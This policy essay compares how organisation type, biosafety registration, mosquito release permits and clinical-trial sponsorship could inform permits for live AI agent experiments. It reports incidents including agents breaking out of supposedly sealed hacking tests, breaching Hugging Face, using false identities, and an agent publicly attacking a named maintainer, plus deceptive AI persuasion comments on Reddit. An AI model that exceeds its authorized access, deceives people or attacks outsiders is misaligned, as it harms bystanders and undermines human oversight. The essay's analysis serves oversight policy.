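The problem with the University of Zurich's experiment was its design, which the researchers carried out roughly as planned. Over four months, they posted 1,783 comments by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, to test whether AI could change people's minds. The comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, comments tailored to the reader's personal characteristics worked best, with a success rate of 18%. The researchers checked every comment for harm, so the system was much less autonomous than the agents at OpenAI or AISI. This close supervision did not help the forum's members, because the researchers checking the comments were also deceiving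 them.

This experiment received the most formal review of the group. The university's ethics committee examined it beforehand, as such committees do for much academic research but seldom for company research. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval. But a spokesperson told the news site 404 Media that the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes. The spokesperson added that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed the recommendations. The Decoder reports that the forum's moderators also complained that the researchers had started tailoring comments to individuals without seeking another review.

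No forum member appears to have noticed the experiment while it was running. The moderators learned of it from the researchers and told the members in April 2025. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the study was important and that telling people would have made it unworkable. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also called the risks minimal and would not block publication, though the researchers later decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was making formal legal demands.

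The researchers asked the moderators to keep their names secret, and a data protection official told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university had run the experiment or individuals had done so on their own initiative. This matters for a rule based on the type of organization, because if a few academics acted on their own, they had the university's standing without much of its supervision.

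OpenAI had studied nearly the same question and, although it is a company, had shown the forum's members more consideration than the university did. According to Retraction Watch, it tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, without posting anything to the forum's members. This method cannot show how people react when they do not suspect an AI.

The AI Village, a nonprofit project, has caused less trouble. Its organizer, Sage, gives several agents their own computers and a shared chat, sets them a goal such as raising money for charity, and lets the public watch. Sage itself decides what the agents may do. On Christmas Day 2025, agents whose goal was to perform acts of kindness sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, one of the designers of the Go programming language, who complained furiously online. Sage responded publicly and told the agents to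 stop sending unsolicited emails. The harm was very small, but Sage had no human check like the one that stopped Andon Labs' agent from writing to MIT, and it learned of the problem from Pike.

### What the cases cannot show

Most of these experiments made the news because an agent misbehaved or somebody objected. Nobody has counted the experiments that went smoothly, so nobody can calculate an incident rate for universities, nonprofits or individuals.

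Even where figures exist, they are not directly comparable. In AISI's test, about one run in 12 went out of bounds. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This nearly 2,000-fold difference is not a reliable measure of how careful each organization was. AISI had deliberately opened the internet to its agents, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained access, most of which probably stayed sealed. The comparison also leaves out the fourth incident, which Anthropic had not yet found.

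Large organizations may also look worse than they are because they keep records. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for misbehavior, whereas a hobbyist may not have saved any. A hobbyist's victims may also be unable to identify him. Hugging Face had good security staff and more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know whose agent had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch. If the operator had been a private person running a downloaded model at home, Hugging Face might never have found out. The public therefore hears about individuals mainly when their agents do something conspicuous, such as publishing an attack on a named person, and individuals' true record could be much worse than it appears.

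Companies have a lot of control over what the public learns about them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for the report. A company that refused to help would have had no incidents in it. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that some companies may have been less forthcoming than OpenAI and Hugging Face. A regulator who ranked organizations by their known incidents would punish the ones that search their records and publish what they find.

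### Does type stand in for competence?

The best argument for a rule based on organization type is that a regulator with a small staff cannot examine every applicant's skill, so it needs a sign of competence that it can check quickly. This argument does not depend on incident rates. An established organization usually has specialists, a security team, enough money to pay for damage and a reputation to lose, while a person experimenting at home may have none of these. Organization type will sometimes be misleading, as would any other sign that a regulator can check quickly.

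Security teams help, as when AISI's limited the damage within an hour, which a hobbyist who was asleep could not have done. But organizations do not automatically apply their skills to every experiment they run. Before July, OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for trouble, but it had not turned that system on for these tests. When it later ran the current version on the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all." A regulator would have learned more by asking whether anyone was watching the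 test than by asking what kind of company was running it.

Established organizations also handle more dangerous systems. AISI could run Mythos 5 without its filters because the developers trust AISI, while access programmes keep most private individuals from using such a model. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. An amateur using the public version of a model may therefore pose less danger than an expert team using the unprotected one, even if the amateur is no more careful.

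The ability to pay for damage is a better reason to care about type. If an agent ruins a small business, a large AI company can pay for the damage and a student probably cannot. But compensation depends on the victim knowing whom to sue, and the organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed the break-ins. Wealth also varies enormously within each type. Organizations that aren't companies, for example, include both rich universities and nonprofits with three employees. A regulator worried about unpaid damages could ask for proof of funds or insurance instead.

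Concern for its reputation can make an organization more careful, but also less willing to disclose problems. In September 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not told him how many times in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorized limits. He also said that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). The charge of secrecy is only partly fair, because Anthropic published a great deal, including a fourth incident that outsiders might never have discovered. But Casar is right that the company started looking only after a competitor had been embarrassed.

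The reputation argument is strongest against people who run agents in public anonymously. Shambaugh's real name was attached to the dispute from the beginning, while the agent's operator could wait to see how it turned out. This is a serious objection, but requiring operators to register under their real names would meet it, and a hobbyist can register as easily as a university can.

An organization's type can therefore probably help a regulator predict whether a victim will be able to find the operator and recover any money. It seems much less useful for predicting whether the experiment will go wrong. In these cases the model, the filters, the internet connection and the monitoring seem to have mattered more, and all of them can differ between two experiments at the same organization.

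### How much would a ban prevent?

Even if some types of organization are safer, barring the others may not prevent many incidents. Suppose, hypothetically, that permitted organizations run 900 experiments a year and 1% cause an incident, while all other organizations run 100 and 3% cause an incident. The permitted organizations would cause nine incidents and the others three, so barring the others would prevent three of the 12.

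In this example, type predicts incidents very well, since the other organizations' experiments are three times as likely to cause one. But barring those organizations prevents only three of the 12 incidents. Halving the rate among the permitted organizations, perhaps by requiring them to monitor every run live, would prevent 4.5 on average without stopping any experiments. The ban would prevent more only if the other organizations had an incident rate above 4.5%, or ran more than 150 experiments at the 3% rate.

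The ban could prevent at most three incidents. If permitted bodies took over all 100 barred experiments and ran them at their usual 1% rate, there would still be one incident, and the ban would prevent two. A government could also bar the others and halve the permitted bodies' incident rate. Doing both would prevent 7.5 incidents, so the example is not an argument against all bans. But it suggests that a government that only bars the others has dealt with the smaller part of the problem.

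All of this assumes that permitted bodies run most of the experiments, which may well be false, since there are far more hobbyists than government institutes. If the permitted bodies run 100 experiments a year and everyone else runs 900, at the same incident rates as before, the others cause 27 of the 28 incidents. A ban that people obeyed would then prevent those 27, while halving the permitted bodies' rate would prevent half an incident a year.

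The count also treats every incident as equally bad. If permitted bodies have the strongest models, one of their incidents might do as much damage as ten of the others'. In the first version of the example, this would greatly strengthen the case for concentrating on permitted bodies. In the second, the others would still cause 27 units of damage, compared with 10 from permitted bodies. The case for a ban therefore depends on how many experiments each group runs and how much harm an average incident does, and no government currently collects either figure.

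## How does biosafety registration decide who may handle dangerous pathogens?

The United States has kept records of experiments with dangerous pathogens and the accidents they cause since 2003, but no government keeps such records for live experiments with AI agents. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must first register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with the Department of Agriculture. ("Select agents" are the microbes and toxins on the government's list, not AI agents.) Registration is in practice a licence, because the program inspects applicants and can refuse them. Universities, companies and government laboratories can all get one.

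### From the list to the certificate

The list includes smallpox, ricin, foot-and-mouth disease and a bacterium that makes plants wilt. Officials review the list every two years. According to APHIS, the Agriculture Department's inspection service, they consider how much harm a pathogen does, whether treatments exist, and whether listing it would seriously hinder research into a remedy. In the latest review, they removed species of *Brucella*, which had been among the pathogens laboratories most often registered with the CDC.

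Researchers may not have to register if they keep only small amounts of a toxin. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017), the limit was 1,000 milligrams for ricin and one milligram for botulinum toxin. Scientists can also ask the program to exempt a weakened strain.

An applicant describes its building, the pathogens it wants, and what work it plans to do and where. It also lists everyone who will have access and names a responsible official, who must have the authority to act for the organization and must make sure it follows the rules. The official must be physically present at the site, not just available by phone or video.

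The FBI then searches its records on the official, the people with access and, if the applicant is a private organization, the organization itself and its owners. It looks for things like serious convictions, illegal drug use and unlawful presence in the country. In 2024 it identified 18 people whom the law bars from access. Four appealed and lost. At the end of that year 8,902 people had approval, which they must renew every three years.

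The program inspects the site before issuing a certificate. *Registration and related security risk assessments*, in the government's online text of the rules (eCFR), limits each certificate to one location, specific pathogens and specific activities, for at most three years. A laboratory must get approval before changing any of these. The program approved 960 such amendments in 2024, and more than half of them altered the description of the work. Even a registered laboratory needs separate permission for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors might need against it.

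Registration can take years. In 2024 the program had 15 applications for new registrations to consider, 12 of them left over from earlier years. It approved seven, including one submitted in 2019. A five-year wait would be too long for an AI experiment, because the model would be obsolete before the experiment could begin.

### Who gets a certificate

The Federal Select Agent Program published its latest annual figures, for 2024, in September 2025. The second column below counts some people more than once because they have access at several organizations.

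| Type of organization | Registered at end of 2024 | Approvals for individual access |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 82 | 3,517 |
| State and local government | 66 | 972 |
| Companies | 39 | 1,221 |
| Federal government | 31 | 2,763 |
| Private nonprofits | 12 | 752 |
| Total | 230 | 9,225 |

In principle, even a private individual can register. The regulations are written mainly for organizations, but they make an individual who gets a certificate his own responsible official. One minor rule depends on the type of organization. It exempts government agencies and public universities, but not private universities, from the FBI's check on the organization and its owners. Staff who handle the pathogens need clearance in either case.

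Identical requirements can produce unequal results. Of the only eight registered organizations approved to work at the highest level of containment, five were federal, two were academic, one was a private nonprofit and none was a company. The registration rules do not reserve these laboratories for public bodies, but the laboratories are extremely expensive to build and run. Similarly, if a permit for AI agent experiments required a security team on duty day and night, hobbyists could apply but almost none would qualify.

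### What the accident reports show

Laboratories must tell the program immediately about any theft, loss or release. A release includes a worker's exposure to a pathogen, so a needle injury or a bite from an infected animal can count even if nothing leaves the building. In 2024 the program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. The missing material was later found in one case, and the program attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping. None of the releases made anyone ill.

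Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 worked at unregistered organizations. The rules exempt hospital and diagnostic laboratories that find a listed pathogen in a patient's sample, provided that they report it and then promptly destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory. Staff may have handled the sample on an open bench before they identified the pathogen.

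These figures show the limits of licensing, which mainly affects people who know they are handling something dangerous. They don't show that unregistered laboratories are careless, because there are presumably many more of them than registered ones, and a laboratory can't take special precautions against a bacterium that nobody has identified. OpenAI and Anthropic were in much the same position as these hospitals, because they believed their hacking tests were sealed.

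The program partly closes this gap by requiring unregistered laboratories to report releases too. Regulators could easily copy this duty for AI by requiring anyone whose agent accidentally reached outsiders to report it, whether or not the test needed permission. They would then start to learn how often this happens, including the many cases where nobody gets hurt.

The program reports that since 2003 work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among their workers and no known illness among the public. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the program, though, and registration has not prevented serious mistakes. In 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that an Army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had for years been shipping live anthrax to other laboratories because its staff thought the spores were dead. Dugway had government staff, guards and a registration,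 but its method of killing the spores was unreliable.

### Rules that come with a grant

Much biological research involves no listed pathogen. Most federal oversight of this work comes through research funding, above all from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. An institution that takes NIH money and works with genetically engineered material must follow the NIH Guidelines, which require it to set up a biosafety committee and register the committee with NIH. The committee assesses the risks of its colleagues' experiments and decides what precautions they need. It must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

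These outside members come closest to representing bystanders in laboratory biosafety. If the University of Zurich's ethics committee had included a moderator from the Reddit forum, it might have asked harder questions about the invented trauma counselor.

NIH wants to replace the Guidelines and took comments on a draft policy until October 19, 2026. According to NIH (2026), the new policy would also cover toxins and natural microbes that cause disease in people. Each institution would have to submit a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for up to four years. Committees could let a single member approve some low-risk work. Institutions would have to post all incident reports on a public website, so people could read them without filing a records request.

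The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, even projects that someone else pays for. The usual penalty for breaking the rules is loss of funding. NIH only encourages everyone else to follow the policy, so a private laboratory that has never had a grant would lose no funding by ignoring it.

Grant conditions would work much the same way for AI. They would cover most universities, which depend on public money, but not a startup with private investors or a person using their own money. They would probably be hardest to apply to the organizations with the most powerful models.

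### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory belonging to Prestige Biotech, a company that dealt in pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. It held nearly a thousand mice and thousands of containers, some labeled HIV, malaria and tuberculosis.

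The laboratory had no federal research grant, so the NIH Guidelines did not apply. The CDC inspected it in 2023 and found no listed pathogens, so the Select Agent Program had little to enforce. City and county officials closed the site under ordinary health and building rules. Federal prosecutors later charged the man who ran it with selling misbranded tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration, not with keeping dangerous microbes.

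A House of Representatives committee that investigated the case criticized the CDC for relying on labels and refusing to test the samples. It also reported that one freezer had been labeled "Ebola". The committee suspected that some labels were missing or false. If so, nobody can be certain what was in the building, because officials destroyed the contents.

The Reedley case is evidence of what a narrow registration system misses. Whether the Select Agent Program applies depends on what a laboratory holds, and whether the NIH Guidelines apply depends on who funds it, so a private laboratory with unlisted microbes can fall outside both. The case is a weaker argument against registering pathogens at all, because a business that ignores building permits would probably ignore other rules too.

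### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has started to address this gap but has not closed it. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on biological research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order directed the White House science office to develop a strategy for research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

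The policy that followed on July 28, 2026 still works mainly through funding. *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued by ASPR, a federal health emergency office, ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. It also targets federally funded research abroad that could threaten public health or security. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that all life sciences research will face more review and reporting. But a company can still do gain-of-function work with its own money if it complies with other laws, such as the select agent rules. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, explains that stopping all such work would take a new statute.

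The policy also identifies dangerous research by the possible consequences of an experiment, whereas earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). This should catch a dangerous experiment on an obscure virus, but it makes the rules harder to apply. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favor tighter regulation worry about the vague wording.

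### Could a regulator list dangerous AI agents?

A regulator for AI agents would face the same choice, but a list would work less well for agents than for pathogens. An agent's danger depends on its model, tools and task, whereas anthrax is dangerous in any laboratory. A list of models would help somewhat, because some models misbehave far more often than others in the same test. But it wouldn't cover the instructions and software around a model, which OpenAI found can greatly change how the model behaves.

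The regulator could instead list combinations, such as any agent that has internet access and runs without its developer's filters against hacking. The ricin limit is a precedent because it depends on the amount as well as the substance. But the regulator would have to update such a list much more often than every two years, and somebody would have to check what tools each agent actually had.

It is also hard to tie a permit for an AI agent to a fixed location, as a biosafety certificate does for a pathogen. An inspector can visit the freezer that holds a virus, but an operator can run an agent on rented computers in several countries and move it in minutes. A permit for an agent would have to specify which accounts it may use, which sites it may visit and how much money it may spend.

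Background checks would probably achieve little. They are meant to keep pathogens away from terrorists and criminals, and nothing suggests that the staff who ran the experiments at OpenAI, AISI or Zurich would have failed one. Requiring a responsible official would be more useful. At OpenAI, it would have helped to have one named person who had to follow up the first warning in May and had the power to stop the tests.

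The comparison also has a more basic weakness, because biosafety registration tries to keep dangerous things inside a laboratory, while a live experiment deliberately puts an agent among outsiders. NIH's draft makes the same distinction by excluding the deliberate release of organisms from its definition of laboratory research. The permits that govern such releases are therefore a better biological model for the Stockholm café.

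### A permit to release mosquitoes

In May 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the British company Oxitec an experimental use permit for genetically modified mosquitoes. Oxitec wanted to release males of the species that spreads dengue, modified to carry a gene that kills their female offspring. Only females bite, so the company hoped the releases would shrink the population without harming anyone.

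The permit allowed releases on up to 6,600 acres in Florida and Texas over two years. Oxitec had to notify the EPA 72 hours before the first release, sample the local mosquitoes every week, and keep checking for at least ten weeks after the last release. It could not release mosquitoes near sewage works, citrus groves or livestock farms, where traces of a common antibiotic might let the females survive. The mosquitoes also carried a gene that made them glow under a special light, so anyone who trapped one could tell where it came from. The EPA could cancel the permit at any time.

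Most of these conditions have a counterpart for AI agents. A permit could limit how many people an agent may contact and for how long, bar it from contacting services such as suicide helplines, and require the operator to make every message traceable and watch for effects after the test. If the agent that attacked Hugging Face had been traceable, the company would not have spent several days without knowing who was responsible. The EPA generally doesn't require a permit for pesticide tests on ten acres or less, and a regulator could likewise exempt an agent that writes to only a dozen people.

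Oxitec needed approval from the state and the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District, but not from each resident, which would have been impossible to get. The district's elected board voted for the project in August 2020, and Oxitec began releasing mosquitoes in spring 2021. This kind of collective consent could work for an online forum with moderators, though it can go against the wishes of the people most affected. In a 2016 vote on an earlier version of the mosquito, the county voted in favor, but the neighborhood where Oxitec then planned its trial voted against.

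The comparison with AI agents is still far from exact. These mosquitoes do not fly far, so the EPA could draw the test area on a map, but an agent on the open web has no such boundary. However, an operator can switch an agent off, while nobody can recall mosquitoes after they are released.

### What AI proposals have borrowed

The best-known AI policy that borrows from biosafety is Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Anthropic introduced them in 2023 and modeled them loosely on the biosafety levels that determine a laboratory's doors, air filters and protective clothing. As a model's dangerous abilities grow, the company must protect it better against theft and misuse. Anthropic decides for itself which level a model has reached, and the policy does not involve registration with a government.

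Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI led a 2023 paper proposing that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, register with the government and report on how they build these models. The paper also considers requiring a licence to release the models or even to train them. It draws on heavily regulated industries in general, not only on biosafety. Registration would cover the development of powerful models, possibly including Google's Gemini, but not the experiments that people run with them, such as Andon Labs' café.

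Stanford University has used the funding route. In 2020, its institute for human-centered AI began withholding certain grants until applicants completed a review of their project's risks to society. This comes closer to registering experiments, because the reviewers look at each project. But it is more like an ethics committee than the Select Agent Program, and it applies only to researchers seeking Stanford funding.

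A scheme based on the mosquito permit would register each release of an agent. The entry would list the model, its tools and accounts, the people it might reach, the dates, the spending limit and the person who can stop it. Companies and hobbyists would fill in the same form. If the regulator refused a hobbyist because nobody would be watching the agent overnight, it would have to refuse a company for the same reason.

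## How do clinical trials decide who is responsible?

Before a new drug is first tested in people in the United States, a sponsor must take legal responsibility for the trial. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) defines a sponsor as "a person who takes responsibility for and initiates a clinical investigation," which can be a drug company, a government agency, a university, some other organization or a private individual. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) likewise covers any "individual, company, institution or organisation" that takes responsibility for starting a trial, managing it and arranging its funding. These rules impose duties on whoever sponsors a trial, so a professor who sponsors one takes on the same obligations as a multinational drug company.

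The University of Arizona's *Sponsor-Investigator Requirements* (2020) warns researchers that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, does not use "sponsor" to mean the funder. A hospital, for example, can sponsor a trial that a charity pays for.

The investigator runs the trial and directs how the drug is given. In a large trial, one company may be the sponsor and dozens of doctors may be investigators. Someone who both starts and runs a trial is a sponsor-investigator and has both sets of duties. Only an individual can be a sponsor-investigator, so if a company runs a trial with its own staff, the company is the sponsor and the staff are investigators. Such a rule would have forced either the University of Zurich or its researchers to accept responsibility in writing for the Reddit experiment before it began.

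The rules on competence apply to the investigator, not to the type of organization. US sponsors may choose only investigators with suitable training and experience, and in the EU the investigator must be a doctor or belong to another profession that national law accepts for the role. Someone with no medical training could in theory sponsor a drug trial, but would need a qualified investigator to run it. Regulators could not copy this directly for AI agents, because no recognized qualification exists for running them.

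### One trial from start to finish

Suppose a small company wants to test a new painkiller. It sends the FDA an application that names the person who will monitor the trial and the person who will review safety information. The application also includes a plan for the coming year, the results of animal tests, how the company makes the drug and anything known about the drug's earlier use in people. Each study needs a protocol, which sets out who can take part, what doses they will get and how staff will watch for harm.

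The company then waits 30 days, and the trial can go ahead if the FDA does not object. The EU's permit for testing high-risk AI systems works in much the same way, but a lack of objection from the FDA is more reassuring because its reviewers have assessed drug applications for decades.

An ethics committee must also approve the trial and keep reviewing it afterwards. The international guideline on good practice recommends at least five members, including one from outside medical science and one from outside the institution. Members with ties to the sponsor or the investigator should not vote.

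Trials usually start with 20 to 80 people in phase 1, which looks mainly at side effects and at what the body does with the drug. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, usually on no more than several hundred patients, and phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand. The FDA concentrates on safety in phase 1, and in later phases it also checks whether the science is good enough to answer the trial's question. The company cannot raise the dose or add many more patients until it has sent the change to the FDA and the ethics committee has approved it, unless the change removes an immediate danger.

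If a patient has a serious medical problem, the investigator must tell the sponsor immediately. The sponsor then has seven days to notify the FDA of an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and 15 days for other serious and unexpected reactions. It must also warn every other investigator who is using the drug. Reporting a reaction does not count as admitting that the drug caused it, which removes one legal reason not to report.

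The FDA can halt a trial by telephone and give its written reasons within 30 days. The sponsor may not recruit anyone else, and existing patients normally stop taking the drug. After a halt, the sponsor can no longer treat the FDA's silence as permission and must wait for a clear answer before resuming. Even without an FDA order, a sponsor that concludes its drug poses an unreasonable risk must end the trial within five working days. The FDA can also bar investigators from using experimental drugs if they repeatedly or deliberately break the rules. This penalty depends on an investigator's record, so it applies equally regardless of how well known they are.

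Once the company has enough data to apply for approval, it must not prolong the trial. It also may not test-market the drug, and it needs the FDA's permission to charge for it. A similar rule would be awkward for Andon Market, which is both a shop and an experiment.

### Contractors, foreign sponsors and insurance

Drug companies often pay contractors to run parts of a trial. Under US rules, a sponsor can transfer duties to a contractor in writing, and the FDA can take action against the contractor as if it were the sponsor. Any duty not transferred in writing stays with the sponsor. EU rules are stricter, and a sponsor can delegate its tasks but keeps the responsibility.

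Either rule would have been useful when Anthropic and its contractor Irregular misunderstood each other about whether a test had internet access. Under the US rule, Anthropic would have been responsible for checking the connection unless a document had given Irregular that job. Under the EU rule, Anthropic would have been responsible even then.

A sponsor from outside the EU generally needs a legal representative inside it, who must make sure the sponsor meets its obligations and receives official letters on its behalf. A country can accept a contact person instead if the trial takes place in no other EU country. The United States requires only that someone with an American address countersign a foreign sponsor's application. If AI regulators copied the European rule, a café owner in Lyon could complain to someone in the EU about an agent from California, but only if the agent's sponsor had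 applied to run the experiment.

EU countries must have a system for compensating injured participants, through insurance or a similar guarantee, and sponsors must use it. US federal rules require neither insurance nor compensation, though researchers running riskier trials must tell participants whether they would be compensated for an injury. The European approach seems better for AI agents because it would protect victims when the operator has little money. But drug trial insurance covers participants, whereas an agent's insurer would have to cover people outside the experiment, and insurers have little experience with claims for harm caused by agents.

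Much of this is similar across countries because regulators and drug companies negotiate common guidelines. The current one is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Its main part took effect in the EU in July 2025, and Galio (2026) reports in *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* that the FDA released its final version that September. A second part, on topics such as remote data collection, takes effect in the EU in January 2027.

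Under the guideline, sponsors should match their precautions to the risk. Before the trial, a sponsor identifies what could seriously harm participants or spoil the results and, where it makes sense, sets acceptable limits. If the trial goes beyond those limits, the sponsor must find out whether the problem affects the whole trial or only one case. When a trial has several sponsors, they share any duty that their agreement doesn't assign. This rule would suit joint efforts like Project Vend.

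The EU may soon ease requirements further for trials that use an approved drug in the approved way and add almost no risk, under a Commission proposal set out in the Council of the European Union's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026). The definition of a sponsor would stay the same.

### A file for an agent experiment

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether volunteers who maintain free software will accept bug fixes from an AI agent, and how long the volunteers spend checking each fix. She plans to run the agent on a public site where developers share code. The file below adapts the drug rules to her experiment. The numbers are invented, and a regulator would need evidence to set real ones.

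| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | The student, under her own name, as sponsor-investigator, with insurance for damage to outsiders |
| Protocol | One named model with its usual safety filters and one account labeled as an AI agent, which may submit fixes and answer questions about them |
| Exposure limit | One fix per project and three replies per fix, with no contact with projects that ban AI contributions |
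| Monitoring | The student approves every message in the first stage. Later she reads the log every 12 hours, and the agent stops if she misses a check |
| Stopping rule | Everything stops after one malicious change, false identity or personal attack, or after two complaints from any 20 projects |
| Incident deadline | 24 hours to tell the people affected and the site, and 72 hours to tell the regulator |
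| Stages | 20 projects whose maintainers have agreed, then 200 others, then 2,000, with an outside review before each increase |

The protocol would have prohibited both of the attacks on maintainers in 2026, because MJ Rathbun used a blog and AISI's agent used false identities. But an agent, unlike a drug, can ignore its instructions, so the student would have to enforce the limits with software, by giving the agent the password to a single website and blocking all others.

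The incident deadline is much shorter than the seven or 15 days for drugs because agents work quickly. But the duty to read the log matters more than the number of days, because even a short deadline achieves little if it starts only when the sponsor notices the problem. Anthropic disclosed Claude's April break-in within a week of discovering it in July, so it would have met a seven-day deadline even though about three months had passed since the break-in.

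Small early stages protect well against common failures but poorly against rare ones. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each project, and the projects are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n projects is (1 − p)^n. At the rate in AISI's hacking test, about one run in 12, the first 20 projects would have an 18% chance of showing no misbehavior, but 200 projects would almost certainly show some. At the rate Anthropic first found, about one run in 23,500, even the stage with 2,000 projects would have a 92% chance of showing none. The student would therefore still need the stopping rule in the last stage.

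Testing in stages also relies on the thing under test staying the same. A drug in phase 3 is the same molecule as in phase 1, but an AI company may replace its model halfway through the student's experiment. Since models behaved so differently in AISI's test, the experiment should probably go back to the first 20 projects when the model changes.

The FDA also has leverage that an AI regulator would lack. Shipping an unapproved drug across state lines is generally illegal, and a trial application gives the sponsor an exemption. The sponsor also needs the trial data to win approval later. The student needs neither an exemption nor approval, so without a new law she has no reason to file anything.

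### When nobody can ask for consent

The comparison with drug trials is weakest on consent. Patients normally agree before they take the drug. In the student's first stage, the maintainers have agreed, but the other people who read the discussion and those who later download the software have not. In the second stage, she approaches 200 projects without asking, because maintainers who expected the agent might check its work more carefully than usual.

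Medicine has a similar problem with unconscious patients. Doctors testing a treatment for cardiac arrest cannot ask the patient for consent and often cannot find a relative in time. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) therefore created what the agency called a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement.

eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets the conditions for enrolling patients without consent. The patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental treatment must offer the patients themselves some prospect of benefit. Investigators must also be unable to get consent in time, identify likely patients beforehand or do the research another way. Where feasible, they must still try to reach a representative or relative while the treatment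 could work, and a relative can object.

When patients cannot consent to an emergency trial, consultation replaces some of the protection they lose. Before the trial, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and publicly announce its plans, risks and expected benefits. An independent committee monitors the data. Afterwards, the researchers publish the results and tell each patient, or the family, what happened. The FDA must authorize such a trial in writing, so the sponsor cannot treat the agency's silence as approval. If an ethics committee refuses, the sponsor must tell the FDA and any other committee that it asks to review the trial, so it cannot hide the refusal while seeking approval elsewhere. According to the FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), there is no provision for waiving these requirements.

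Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* describes the result as the community in essence consenting. This overstates the community's role, because researchers have to consult the community but the ethics committee decides, and the community has no vote. Florida Keys residents had more power over Oxitec's mosquitoes because they could vote out the board that approved them.

The EU limits emergency trials to minimal risk and burden compared with the standard treatment, while an American emergency trial can involve more risk if the possible benefit to the patient justifies it. The EU rule also requires the investigator to seek consent as soon as possible afterwards, but it does not require consultation with the community.

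The student could not use the American exception, because nobody's life depends on her experiment and a free bug fix is of little benefit to someone who has to spend an evening checking it. But she may not need the exception, because the general federal rules on human research allow researchers to skip consent when the risk is minimal, as Michigan State University notes. Her experiment might meet that standard if the agent stays within its protocol, though whether it will is part of what she is testing. An experiment using an agent with hacking skills and no filters would qualify under neither rule, because the risk to strangers is serious and they gain nothing from it.

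She could still consult maintainers beforehand, as emergency medical trials do with the public. She might announce that an agent will submit fixes at some point in the next six months, without saying where, and then tell each maintainer afterwards. Most maintainers would probably have forgotten the announcement by the time a fix arrived. She could also let projects opt out in advance. In the 2000s, people who did not want to join an American emergency trial of a blood substitute called PolyHeme could wear a special bracelet, though presumably few did. Refusing would be much easier online, since a project could post a notice that agents' software checks automatically.

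### Experiments that nobody has to review

A company that tests a drug on people needs an ethics committee's approval, whoever pays for the trial. If the same company tests an AI agent on people, it usually doesn't need that approval. The Common Rule, the general set of federal rules on human research, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. BRANY's *When an Investigator is also a Sponsor* explains that a federally funded drug trial may have to follow these rules as well as the FDA's. Most large universities receive federal money, and many of them choose to review their privately funded studies too. The Common Rule doesn't require a software company to get approval for studies it funds itself. The effect is similar to a type rule that is stricter for universities than for companies, although nobody designed it as one.

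In January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw for a week to learn whether happier or gloomier posts would change what they wrote. A Cornell University professor helped write up the results. Cornell's review board decided it did not have to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment itself and the professor had seen only the results.

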